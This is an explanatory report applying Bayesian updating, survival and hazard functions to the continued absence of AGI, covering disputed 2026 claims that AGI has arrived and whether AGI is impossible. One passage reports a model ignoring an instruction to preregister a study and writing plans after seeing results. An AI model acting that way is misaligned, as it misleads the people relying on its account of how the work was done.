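# What the continued absence of AGI implies for AI timelines and takeoff speed

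## How not seeing something can count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It has been an aim of AI research since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. Most observers think nobody has achieved it yet, though some now dispute this. Definitions also differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, uses "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI under a stricter definition takes at least as long to achieve, so its absence at any given date is usually less surprising.

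A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, and may include some probability that it never does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses "short timelines" to mean that Exceptional AGI arrives before the end of this decade. It considers a broad range of timelines plausible, partly because existing forecasts vary widely and partly because technological progress is hard to forecast. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, identifies the central question as whether more computing power and data will take existing deep learning methods (the training of large artificial neural networks) to AGI, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches.

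Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has very large economic effects before the most powerful systems arrive; in a fast one, the most powerful systems arrive first. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from the date of AGI. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011) argued that if AI reached roughly human level and no takeoff followed soon after, people should sharply lower their estimate that one would ever come. The seventy years without AGI are direct evidence about its date, but they are evidence about takeoff only to the extent that a person believes the two are connected.

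### The rule, and two forecasters

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for learning from those years. Let F be the probability that a hypothesis H about AGI assigned in advance to AGI arriving by now. The probability it assigned to AGI still being absent is then 1 − F. This is H's survival probability, a term from the statistics of lifetimes, applied here to the wait for AGI. Since AGI is still absent, we multiply the weight on H by 1 − F and the weight on each rival hypothesis by its own survival probability. We then scale all the weights up by the same factor so that they sum to one again.

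With only two hypotheses, A and B, it is easier to work in odds:

new odds of A to B = old odds × (1 − F for A) / (1 − F for B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

Suppose an onlooker finds two forecasters, Early and Late, equally credible. Early gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Late gave it 10%. If the year ends without AGI, the likelihood ratio of Early's view to Late's is 0.5 to 0.9, so even odds become 5:9. The onlooker should then put about 36% on Early's view of AI progress and 64% on Late's.

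Early has lost ground but is far from refuted, because it gave a 50% chance to AGI not having arrived by now. Even against a rival who had ruled out AGI by 2026, Early's odds would only halve. For a forecaster's odds against that rival to fall by a factor of ten or more, the forecaster must have put at least 90% on AGI being here already. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* made a similar argument in response to the familiar gibe that believers in AI keep getting their dates wrong. The commenter said that AI's failure to arrive should weaken belief in it only a little, unless the believer was highly confident of an early date.

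A hypothesis with F equal to zero loses no support from the absence of AGI. For example, the hypothesis that AGI needs training runs costing $10 billion or more gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the decades before anyone could pay for such a run, so its absence in those decades hardly counts against the hypothesis. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most informative evidence about the scaling question will come at that scale. The hypothesis may still become more probable, but only because its rivals become less probable. If every hypothesis under consideration gave the same F, the absence of AGI would not change their relative probabilities, however large F was.

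The reasoning so far uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. AI systems have also improved a great deal, and that progress is evidence with its own likelihood ratio. If the progress up to 2026 was twice as probable on Early's view as on Late's, given that AGI did not arrive, the odds go from 5:9 to 10:9 and Early is slightly ahead again.

### Why the evidence has to cut both ways

Had AGI arrived by the end of 2026, the odds would have gone to 5:1 in Early's favour, or about 83%. The onlooker had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then, midway between the two forecasts. A 30% chance of rising to 83% and a 70% chance of falling to 36% average out at 50%, the onlooker's starting probability. In general, the average of a person's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, should equal their present belief. If the average were higher, the person could expect to become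 more confident and should be more confident already. So anyone who would have counted AGI's arrival as evidence for Early has to count its absence as evidence against Early, though the less likely outcome changes the belief more.

People can often predict the direction in which their beliefs will change. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of a scientist who does not believe in God but grants some tiny chance, at each moment, that God will appear before her in a tower of flames. She can predict that each moment without flames should make her very slightly more of an atheist. In another example, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a traveller in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill. The traveller therefore puts the chance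 of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downriver will say so. The traveller is therefore 80% sure of passing that spot without seeing a sign, which would raise the estimated chance of death to 10%. It is rational to expect this increase and still start at 8%, because there is also a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering the estimate to zero.

Carlsmith adds a limit on such foreseeable changes: nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence in something will later grow x-fold. The onlooker's credence in Late's view rose from 50% to 64%, a factor of about 1.29, so the onlooker could have given that rise at most a 78% chance beforehand. The actual chance was 70%, which is within the limit.

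He also complains of people who accept early warning signs as support for their fears but stay just as worried when no signs come. The same rule applies to AGI timelines. Someone who expects AGI early and counts each startling new model as confirmation has to lose some confidence after a year without such models. Sceptics who count missed AGI dates as evidence also have to give up some of their scepticism whenever an AI system does something they had considered improbable.

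### Reweighting and truncation

So far the example has only moved weight between forecasters. What each of them should now believe about the years ahead is a separate matter, and discussions of AGI's absence often run the two together. Early had put half the available probability on dates that have gone by without AGI. Those dates are no longer possible, and the remaining ones have to carry the whole of the probability. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t, then after an uneventful wait up to t, the chance of arrival by a later date u is

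(F(u) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This step, called truncation, happens within a single hypothesis and doesn't involve judging whether the hypothesis is any good. Even a forecaster with no competitors has to do it. Reweighting happens between hypotheses and does require judging how good they are.

*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) applies truncation step by step to an agent who persists with an option whose payoff may increase at some unknown time or never. After each fruitless period, the agent divides the probability of every remaining date by one minus the probability it had given to the period that just passed. "Never" remains possible throughout, and its probability reaches one if every date passes. Economists use a similar method in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where the model's households revise their timelines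 for transformative AI every year by Bayesian filtering.

We can see both effects together if Early spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and Late spreads the remaining 90% evenly over the thirty years from 2027 to 2056.

| | Early | Late | The onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by end of 2026 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Survival probability | 50% | 90% | 70% |
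| Onlooker's weight, before and after | 50% → 36% | 50% → 64% | |
| Chance of AGI by end of 2031, as first stated | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| The same, given no AGI by end of 2026 | 50% | 17% | 29% |

The onlooker's 29% needs both steps. Truncating the two forecasts but averaging them at the old equal weights gives 33%, while reweighting the forecasters but keeping their original probabilities for 2027 to 2031 gives 19%. A shortcut is to apply the truncation formula to the onlooker's combined forecast, which again gives (50 − 30) / 70, or 29%. Someone who has one overall timeline, and has never split it into hypotheses, therefore does the reweighting without noticing when they truncate it.

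### Later dates and longer waits

The hazard rate, which engineers call the failure rate, is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived so far. It is the truncation formula with u set one year after t. Early originally put 5% on 2027, but by the start of that year only 50% of the original probability is left, so the hazard rate is 5/50, or 10%. For Late it is 3/90, about 3.3%. Although Early spreads its probability evenly across years, its hazard rate rises to 11% in 2028 and 50% in 2035, because the same 5% becomes a larger part of what remains. In continuous time, the hazard rate is the probability density divided by one minus the cumulative probability, which is how a commenter in the 2011 thread expressed it.

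Each year without AGI multiplies the odds of Early to Late by one minus Early's hazard rate for that year, divided by one minus Late's. For 2027 this factor is 0.90/0.967, or about 0.93, so if AGI didn't arrive that year, the probability of Early would fall only from 36% to 34%.

Truncation always moves the expected date of AGI later if the missed dates had some probability, because removing the lowest values from an average raises it. (A forecaster who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite expected date and must use the median.) In the example, Early's median also moves later, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, and Late's moves from some time in 2040 to the end of 2041.

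It does not follow that the expected remaining wait gets longer. Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, write m(t) for the expected time still to go at date t and r(t) for the hazard rate, and state the relation

m′(t) = r(t)m(t) − 1

where m′(t) is the rate at which the remaining wait changes. The expected date is t + m(t). Its own rate of change is r(t)m(t), which is never negative, and this is the result about later dates over again. The remaining wait shortens when r(t)m(t) is below 1, holds steady when it equals 1 and lengthens when it is above 1.

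Under Early, the expected wait for AGI shortens as AGI stays absent, even though the expected date moves later. At the end of 2026, the expected wait is five years, which puts the expected date at the end of 2031. If AGI is still absent at the end of 2030, the expected wait is three years, which puts the date at the end of 2033. A hazard rate that rises throughout always shortens the expected wait in this way. *Some More Properties of the Unit-Gompertz Distribution* (2020) applies this result to one family of distributions.

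*Mean Residual Life Ageing Intensity Function* (2024) notes that with a constant hazard rate (the exponential distribution), the expected wait never changes. A forecaster who assumes a steady hazard rate of 5% a year will say "about twenty years" in every decade. That forecaster is being consistent, despite the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away.

The expected wait can also lengthen as time passes. Bradley and Gupta (2002) discuss a wait of the form a + bt in *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life*, where t is the time already waited and a and b are positive. If a is ten years and b is one half, the expected wait starts at ten years and rises to fifteen after ten years without AGI, while the hazard rate falls from 15% to 10% a year. Someone who thought that AGI would be either quite easy or very hard would reason along these lines, since each failure makes "quite easy" less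 believable.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* disputes that probabilities of this kind explain when absence is evidence. It attacks the view that absence counts when people had a high expectation of finding something. Brewer argues that researchers in the sciences of the deep past typically have no such expectation, yet still appeal to absence. The odds form escapes part of this objection, because it needs only a difference between the probabilities that the hypotheses assign. Late's 10% still yields a ratio of 0.9 against a rival who gave zero, which is weak evidence. Brewer proposes that an appeal to absence is worth making because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. That fits AGI rather well, since the sums are easy and most of the room for disagreement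 lies in four assumptions behind them.

This argument assumes that AGI is actually absent. If AGI might exist without anyone having recognised it, we have observed only that nobody has recognised it. If people would recognise AGI 80% of the time, the survival probability becomes 1 − 0.8F, which is 60% for Early and 92% for Late, and the final probability of Early is 39% instead of 36%.

The absence of AGI counts as evidence only if there were serious attempts to build it. A year in which nobody tried anything that could have worked should not be counted as a failed attempt. Counting from 1956 gives many more failures than counting from the start of large-scale deep learning.

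The hypotheses must be on record in advance. Early loses probability because it assigned 50% to the missed dates beforehand, but if a theorist announces in 2027 that their theory had always implied 2040, that theory loses nothing. A forecast made in 2024 already accounts for AGI not having arrived by then, so AGI's continued absence counts against it only to the extent that it put probability on the years since. Counting the whole period from 1956 against it would penalize it twice for the same failures.

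Finally, absence counts as evidence only if the observer could have seen something else. Carlsmith applies the absence rule to superintelligent machines with "anthropic effects aside". This qualification matters because if the arrival of AGI would have left nobody alive to notice it, everyone who looks will find it absent, whichever hypothesis is true. It is then no longer clear that 1 − F is the right number to multiply by. A commenter in the 2011 thread also raised this possibility, and admitted to finding such reasoning very confusing.

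## Whether AGI is in fact absent in late 2026

Every calculation so far has assumed that AGI has not arrived. In 2026 several well-placed people said it had, including four academics writing in *Nature* and senior executives at Nvidia and OpenAI. Much of the dispute is about what "AGI" means.

### Four definitions

This report has so far used the definition of AGI from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecasting study for the funder Open Philanthropy. AGI in this sense can do "virtually any" cognitive task for no more than a human would cost, and it can be either a single system or a collection of narrower ones working together. Showing that it had arrived would require results from nearly the whole range of cognitive work and data on what the systems cost to run.

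ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had memorised how to do every existing job would not qualify, because the relevant evidence is how much practice a system needs to become good at something new.

HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* gives OpenAI's own definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" is less demanding than "virtually any", but the systems would have to outperform people rather than just match them. The evidence would have to come from real jobs done with little supervision.

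The fourth definition is a checklist of ten very different tasks. It comes from a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they agreed that success on at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

### The academic case that AGI is here

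Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they define general intelligence as competence across many domains, with real strength in each. They argue that a machine shouldn't have to be perfect or master every field, since no individual human does. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that current models have reached the first two, and that most people never reach the third. On the first tier, researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the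 actual humans to be human.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give good answers to anything typed at it without being at all intelligent. This objection matters a great deal to whether machines think, but much less to timelines, because Davidson defines AGI only by performance. A look-up table that did the world's mental work at human cost would be AGI by his definition.

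Daniel Story's objection bears more directly on timelines. The *Nature* piece's starting definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but it later dismisses the demand for tasks involving movement and the physical world as anthropocentric. Story pointed out that the starting definition was itself anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, likewise objects that the piece slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

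The two definitions differ in which humans the machine has to match. Chen and colleagues compare it with one person, and since no person can do everything, the machine doesn't have to either. Davidson compares it with humans task by task, so it has to match a translator at translating and an accountant at accounting. A system could be as general as any individual and still be worse than the relevant specialist in thousands of occupations. Davidson's definition also includes cost, whereas Chen and colleagues treat efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not as part of its definition. They could therefore be right while AGI in Davidson's sense remains absent.

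### The claims from industry

Company leaders have offered less argument. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

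Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips. That is a reason to give Huang's word less weight, but it doesn't show what Astra can or can't do. Other executives with much to gain from AI disagreed with him. Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft thinks AGI is still far off and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it is some years away.

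The claims became bolder in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the proof holds up, it belongs in the highest of Chen and colleagues' three tiers. It would still be an achievement in one field, by a mathematician and a machine together, and Davidson's definition is mostly about breadth. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was already here. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify the system he meant or present specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote only that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

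### Astra's two scores

The most detailed argument has been about Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. This test puts an AI system into a series of small turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses (the software around a model that controls its tools and memory). Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

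Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Better memory helped more here than extra reasoning. TNW adds that a harness from Nvidia also helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, taking it from 30.2% to clearing every level. Sources disagree about who can use the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW describes it as a set of documented features that any developer can call.

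Which score matters again depends on the definition. Davidson allows AGI to be a collection of parts, so a model with good memory software is a fair candidate, and 99.9% is the natural score to use. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short using that harness.

Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not have proved that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize said so when it launched the benchmark, and after testing Astra it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people do. Marcus (2026) raised a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he called his view very tentative. He found the result impressive but expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he said the key unknown was how robust its ability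 to model new situations would be.

The result should still change people's views somewhat. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves needed to keep separating humans from AI, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. If AGI is defined by efficient learning, this is the right kind of evidence, though it comes from a narrow range of tasks.

### What systems still failed to do in 2026

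Astra did not meet Davidson's cost condition even on ARC-AGI-3, where it solved nearly everything. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for roughly 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

Astra's scores on other tests were uneven. According to OpenAI's own figures, listed by AGI Society, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell whether 59.3% is better or worse than a competent professional would do. TNW also cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra's rate of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) on a knowledge benchmark was 51%. That was down from 92%,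 but Astra got worse at banking support and scientific programming.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, against a deliberately modest definition of AGI: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that it "almost" met the definition. The model wrote an original economics paper that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, and it took less than an hour of his time. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything, and he judged it unpublishable as it stood. The model also never preregistered the study, though he had told it to, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results. When he asked for a course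 on W. H. Auden's reading list, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until he complained. It also planned a plausible business, but Mollick stopped before testing whether it could run one.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk by pointing to AI's failures in the physical world. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of data. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's example matters most under ARC Prize's definition, which is about how quickly a system learns. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so the example matters only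 to the extent that driving is one, and a robot's clumsy hands would not matter.

On this evidence, AGI in Davidson's sense is still absent. Current systems match or beat experts at much mental work, but they do too badly at long, open-ended work to meet the "virtually any" requirement in his definition.

### How the definition changes the update

Of the two forecasters from the previous section, Early gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Late gave it a 10% chance. Suppose they were using Davidson's definition of AGI, and had also made forecasts for a weaker definition and a stricter one.

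| Definition | Early's forecast | Late's forecast | Outcome | Onlooker's weight on Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: holds a conversation like a person and passes expert exams | 90% | 40% | Arrived | 50% → 69% |
| Davidson's | 50% | 10% | Absent | 50% → 36% |
| Strict: beats the best specialist at everything | 5% | 1% | Absent | 50% → 49% |

Under the weak definition, AGI has arrived, which favours Early, who thought this more likely. Under the strict definition, AGI is absent, but both forecasters expected that, so its absence barely changes the odds between them.

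The onlooker should consider all three rows together, since they describe the same world. Any system that met Davidson's definition would also meet the weak one, so the chance of the weak kind arriving without Davidson's kind, as happened, was 40% (90 minus 50) under Early and 30% (40 minus 10) under Late. This moves the odds to 4:3 in Early's favour, or 57%. The strict definition adds nothing more, because any system that met it would also meet Davidson's. With these made-up numbers, someone who notices only that AGI is absent moves towards Late, while someone who also notices that the weak kind arrived moves a little towards Early.

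People may also be unsure whether current systems meet Davidson's definition. Using only that definition, the weight on Early should be 83% if AGI is here and 36% if it is not. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance AGI is here can average these figures with weights of 20% and 80%, which gives about 45%. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning.

The definition of AGI also affects estimates of takeoff speed. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests that people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. If they measure takeoff from that milder milestone, the time from AGI to superintelligence looks longer, even when they expect the same events on the same dates as everyone else.

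### Moving the definition afterwards

Suppose that at the end of 2026, Early's supporters say they only ever meant the weak kind of AGI. They claim a success, apply the 50% and 10% forecasts, and raise their confidence in Early to 83%. This is a mistake, because those forecasts were for a different kind of AGI. If AGI in Davidson's sense arrived in 2027, Late's supporters could make the opposite mistake by insisting that only the strict kind counts and recording another year of absence.

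Someone who can always find a definition of AGI under which their own side has won learns nothing from the outcome. They would claim victory whichever forecaster was right, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Each camp accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* says companies stretch the term to fit whatever they have just released. Its main example is Huang, whose definition has indeed changed. In 2023, according to HotNews, he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years. In March 2026, when an interviewer asked about an AI that could build a billion-dollar company, he said AGI had been achieved, and in September he gave no definition. The fair way to judge his 2023 forecast is by its 2023 wording, and on that wording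 he has a decent case that it came true.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the reverse charge against sceptics, that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The bet predates Astra by nearly two years, so Marcus did not invent the tasks in response to it. But choosing between two existing definitions after seeing the results can still bias the verdict.

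The bet is harder to bias, because Marcus and Brundage settled the tasks and the pass mark in advance. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that three days later he thought Astra might satisfy one or two. He could concede those without arguing over the meaning of AGI, because the pass mark was eight. Anyone who finds the tasks too hard can give the bet less weight, but the number of tasks completed stays the same.

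The fixed terms of a forecast have to be quite detailed to work. A forecast that some AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would have come true with one harness and, based on Astra's results, failed with the other. A usable forecast specifies the harness, the spending limit, the deadline and who will judge the result, so that the probability and the recorded outcome refer to the same event.

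## How much the wait supports the view that AGI is impossible

Early and Late, the two forecasters in the earlier examples, disagree about when AGI will arrive, but both are sure that it will. Other people think nobody can ever build it. If they are right, every year will pass without AGI, so each year that does makes their view slightly more probable. The calculation is the same as in a search for an object that may not be there.

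### Searching a desk that may not hold the letter

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a person looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in one of the desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time. After several empty drawers, how likely is the letter to be in the desk at all, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

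One student solved the problem by imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in the desk and two outside it. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain, and 8 − i of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
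|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

For n drawers and a starting probability L that the letter is in the desk, the hope functions give two chances after i empty drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk is L(n − i)/(n − Li), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − Li). Each empty drawer makes all the remaining places more likely, including those outside the desk, so the searcher should grow more hopeful about the next drawer but less hopeful that the letter is in the desk at all. But a searcher who starts out certain that the letter is in the desk stays certain however many drawers are empty, just as someone with no doubt that AGI is possible would keep that belief through any number of failures.

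Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, about the desk or about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Thirty-five recognised that the overall chance falls and 27 that the immediate chance rises, but only 12 got both directions right. Nobody gave the correct numbers. Two-thirds of the answers kept one of the two probabilities fixed. One student wrote that the chance was 80%, "and that's it!" Others compared the search to a lottery or to coin tosses. They had learned that past tosses don't affect the next one, and wrongly applied this to drawers.

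The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. In one group a third of the students got the answer right, and in a second more than half of the answers were correct. But none of the same 163 people then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. Waiting for AGI is more like waiting for the bus, so people's intuitions about it probably aren't reliable either.

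The chance of success on the next try does not always rise after a failure. Suppose a drunk man tries his keys in the dark and keeps forgetting which ones he has tried. If he has the right bunch, each attempt has the same chance of success, so each failure lowers both the chance that he has the right bunch and the chance that the next key will work. If the person at the desk searched this way, seven failures would lower the chance that the letter is in the desk from 80% to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try from 10% to about 8%.

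### The 2011 calculation

Let p be the probability that AGI is possible, before counting any failures, and let S(t) be the chance that it has still not arrived by date t if it is possible. AGI can be absent at t because it is possible but late, which has probability pS, or because it is impossible, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that AGI is possible, given its absence, is therefore

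pS / (pS + 1 − p)

In odds form, the absence multiplies the odds of "possible" to "impossible" by S.

In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, the essayist Gwern and other commenters apply this formula with p set at 0.9 and the date of AGI spread evenly over 2000 to 2100. Belief that AGI is possible is still 0.89 after 11 years without it and 0.82 after 50, but it falls to 0.47 after 90 years, 0.15 after 98 and zero after 100. For 2026, S is 0.74 and belief is 0.87, so 26 years without AGI have lowered that belief by only about three percentage points.

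The commenters also tried other assumptions about when AGI would arrive if it is possible. The table gives their results and adds results from the same formula for 2026 and the dates they skipped.

| If AGI is possible, its date follows | 2011 | 2026 | 2050 | 2070 | 2080 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even spread over 2000–2100 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| A normal curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
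| A normal curve around 2050, standard deviation 17 years | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| A constant yearly chance, average wait 50 years (exponential) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Five breakthroughs in a row, averaging 10 years each (gamma) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The wider normal curve roughly matches a survey in which the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. The commenter who made this comparison noted that it is imperfect, because the survey seems to have asked for the overall chance of AI by each date, while calculating S requires the chance assuming AI is possible.

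If AGI doesn't arrive, belief that it is possible falls sooner under a forecast concentrated in a few years, because the forecast's probability runs out sooner. The narrow normal curve puts most of its probability in the years around 2050 and has only about 2% left by 2070. If AGI still hasn't arrived by then, the believer's odds go from 9:1 in favour of "possible" to about 5:1 against. The forecast with a constant yearly chance still has 25% left in 2070, which leaves the believer with a 0.69 probability that AGI is possible. Before the narrow curve's peak the order is different, and by 2026 the constant-chance forecast has lost the most probability because its most likely years come first.

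Belief that AGI is possible falls faster during the wait if AGI needs more steps, which one reader of the thread found odd. The law of large numbers is relevant here, although another reader who asked about it was told it wasn't. If the total expected wait stays at 50 years, dividing it into more independent steps lets long and short delays cancel out, so the total is more likely to be close to 50. The standard deviation is 50 years with one step and about 22 with five.

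### Testing the thread's moral

The formula quantifies the thread's conclusion that missed dates should only slightly lower believers' confidence that AGI is possible, unless they had confidently expected it early. A believer who starts at 90% should fall to 50% only if they had put 89% of the probability, assuming AGI is possible, on dates that have now passed. If they had put 50% on those dates, they should fall only to 82%. If they had been 95% sure that AGI, if possible, would come by 2000, they should have fallen to 31% at the end of that year.

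That conclusion holds for a single cautious forecast, but it understates how much the wait should change the minds of people who keep renewing their forecasts. The forecaster from earlier, who has said "about twenty years" in every decade since 1956, assumes a 5% chance of AGI each year if it is possible at all. A single year without AGI should barely change this forecaster's view. But if AGI is possible, the chance of seeing none in seventy years is 0.95^70, or under 3%. A forecaster who began 90% sure that AGI was possible should now be about 20% sure.

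This forecaster is in the same position as the drunk man with the keys. The estimate of "about twenty years" holds only if AGI is possible, which becomes less likely as the wait goes on, and the overall chance of AGI in the coming year falls from 4.5% to about 1%. Decades of missed dates are therefore a good argument against this forecaster, but a weak one against someone who in 1956 expected AGI in the 2040s.

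The drop in p also looks small partly because p starts so high. Halving the odds lowers p from 90% to 82% for a believer, but from 50% to 33% for someone who was undecided. The thread also starts counting in 2000, so its figure of 90% must already account for the failures from 1956 to 1999. The only alternative it considers to AGI in this century is that AGI is impossible.

### Impossible, or centuries away

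AGI's absence in 2026 has a probability of one both on the view that AGI is impossible and on the view that it is possible but cannot arrive before 2200. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore 1, and will remain 1 until 2200. The absence alone should not change the odds a person gave the two views in 1956.

Leaving out distant dates makes impossibility look better supported than it is, because a century without AGI rules out only the dates in that century. Suppose a person gives 10% to AGI being impossible, 10% to AGI arriving in 2200 or later, and 80% to an even spread over 2000 to 2100. If AGI is absent in 2026, the first two have each risen to about 13%. If it is still absent in 2090, each has risen to 36%, so the probability that AGI is possible is 64%, compared with 47% in the thread's version. By 2100 that probability is 50%, compared with zero in the thread's version.

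Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar argument in 2012 with a toy model, which the online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes in its notes. In the model, a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives, and nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%, so that weighting is almost ruled out. But those 56 years barely help distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million, because their probability is about 76% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

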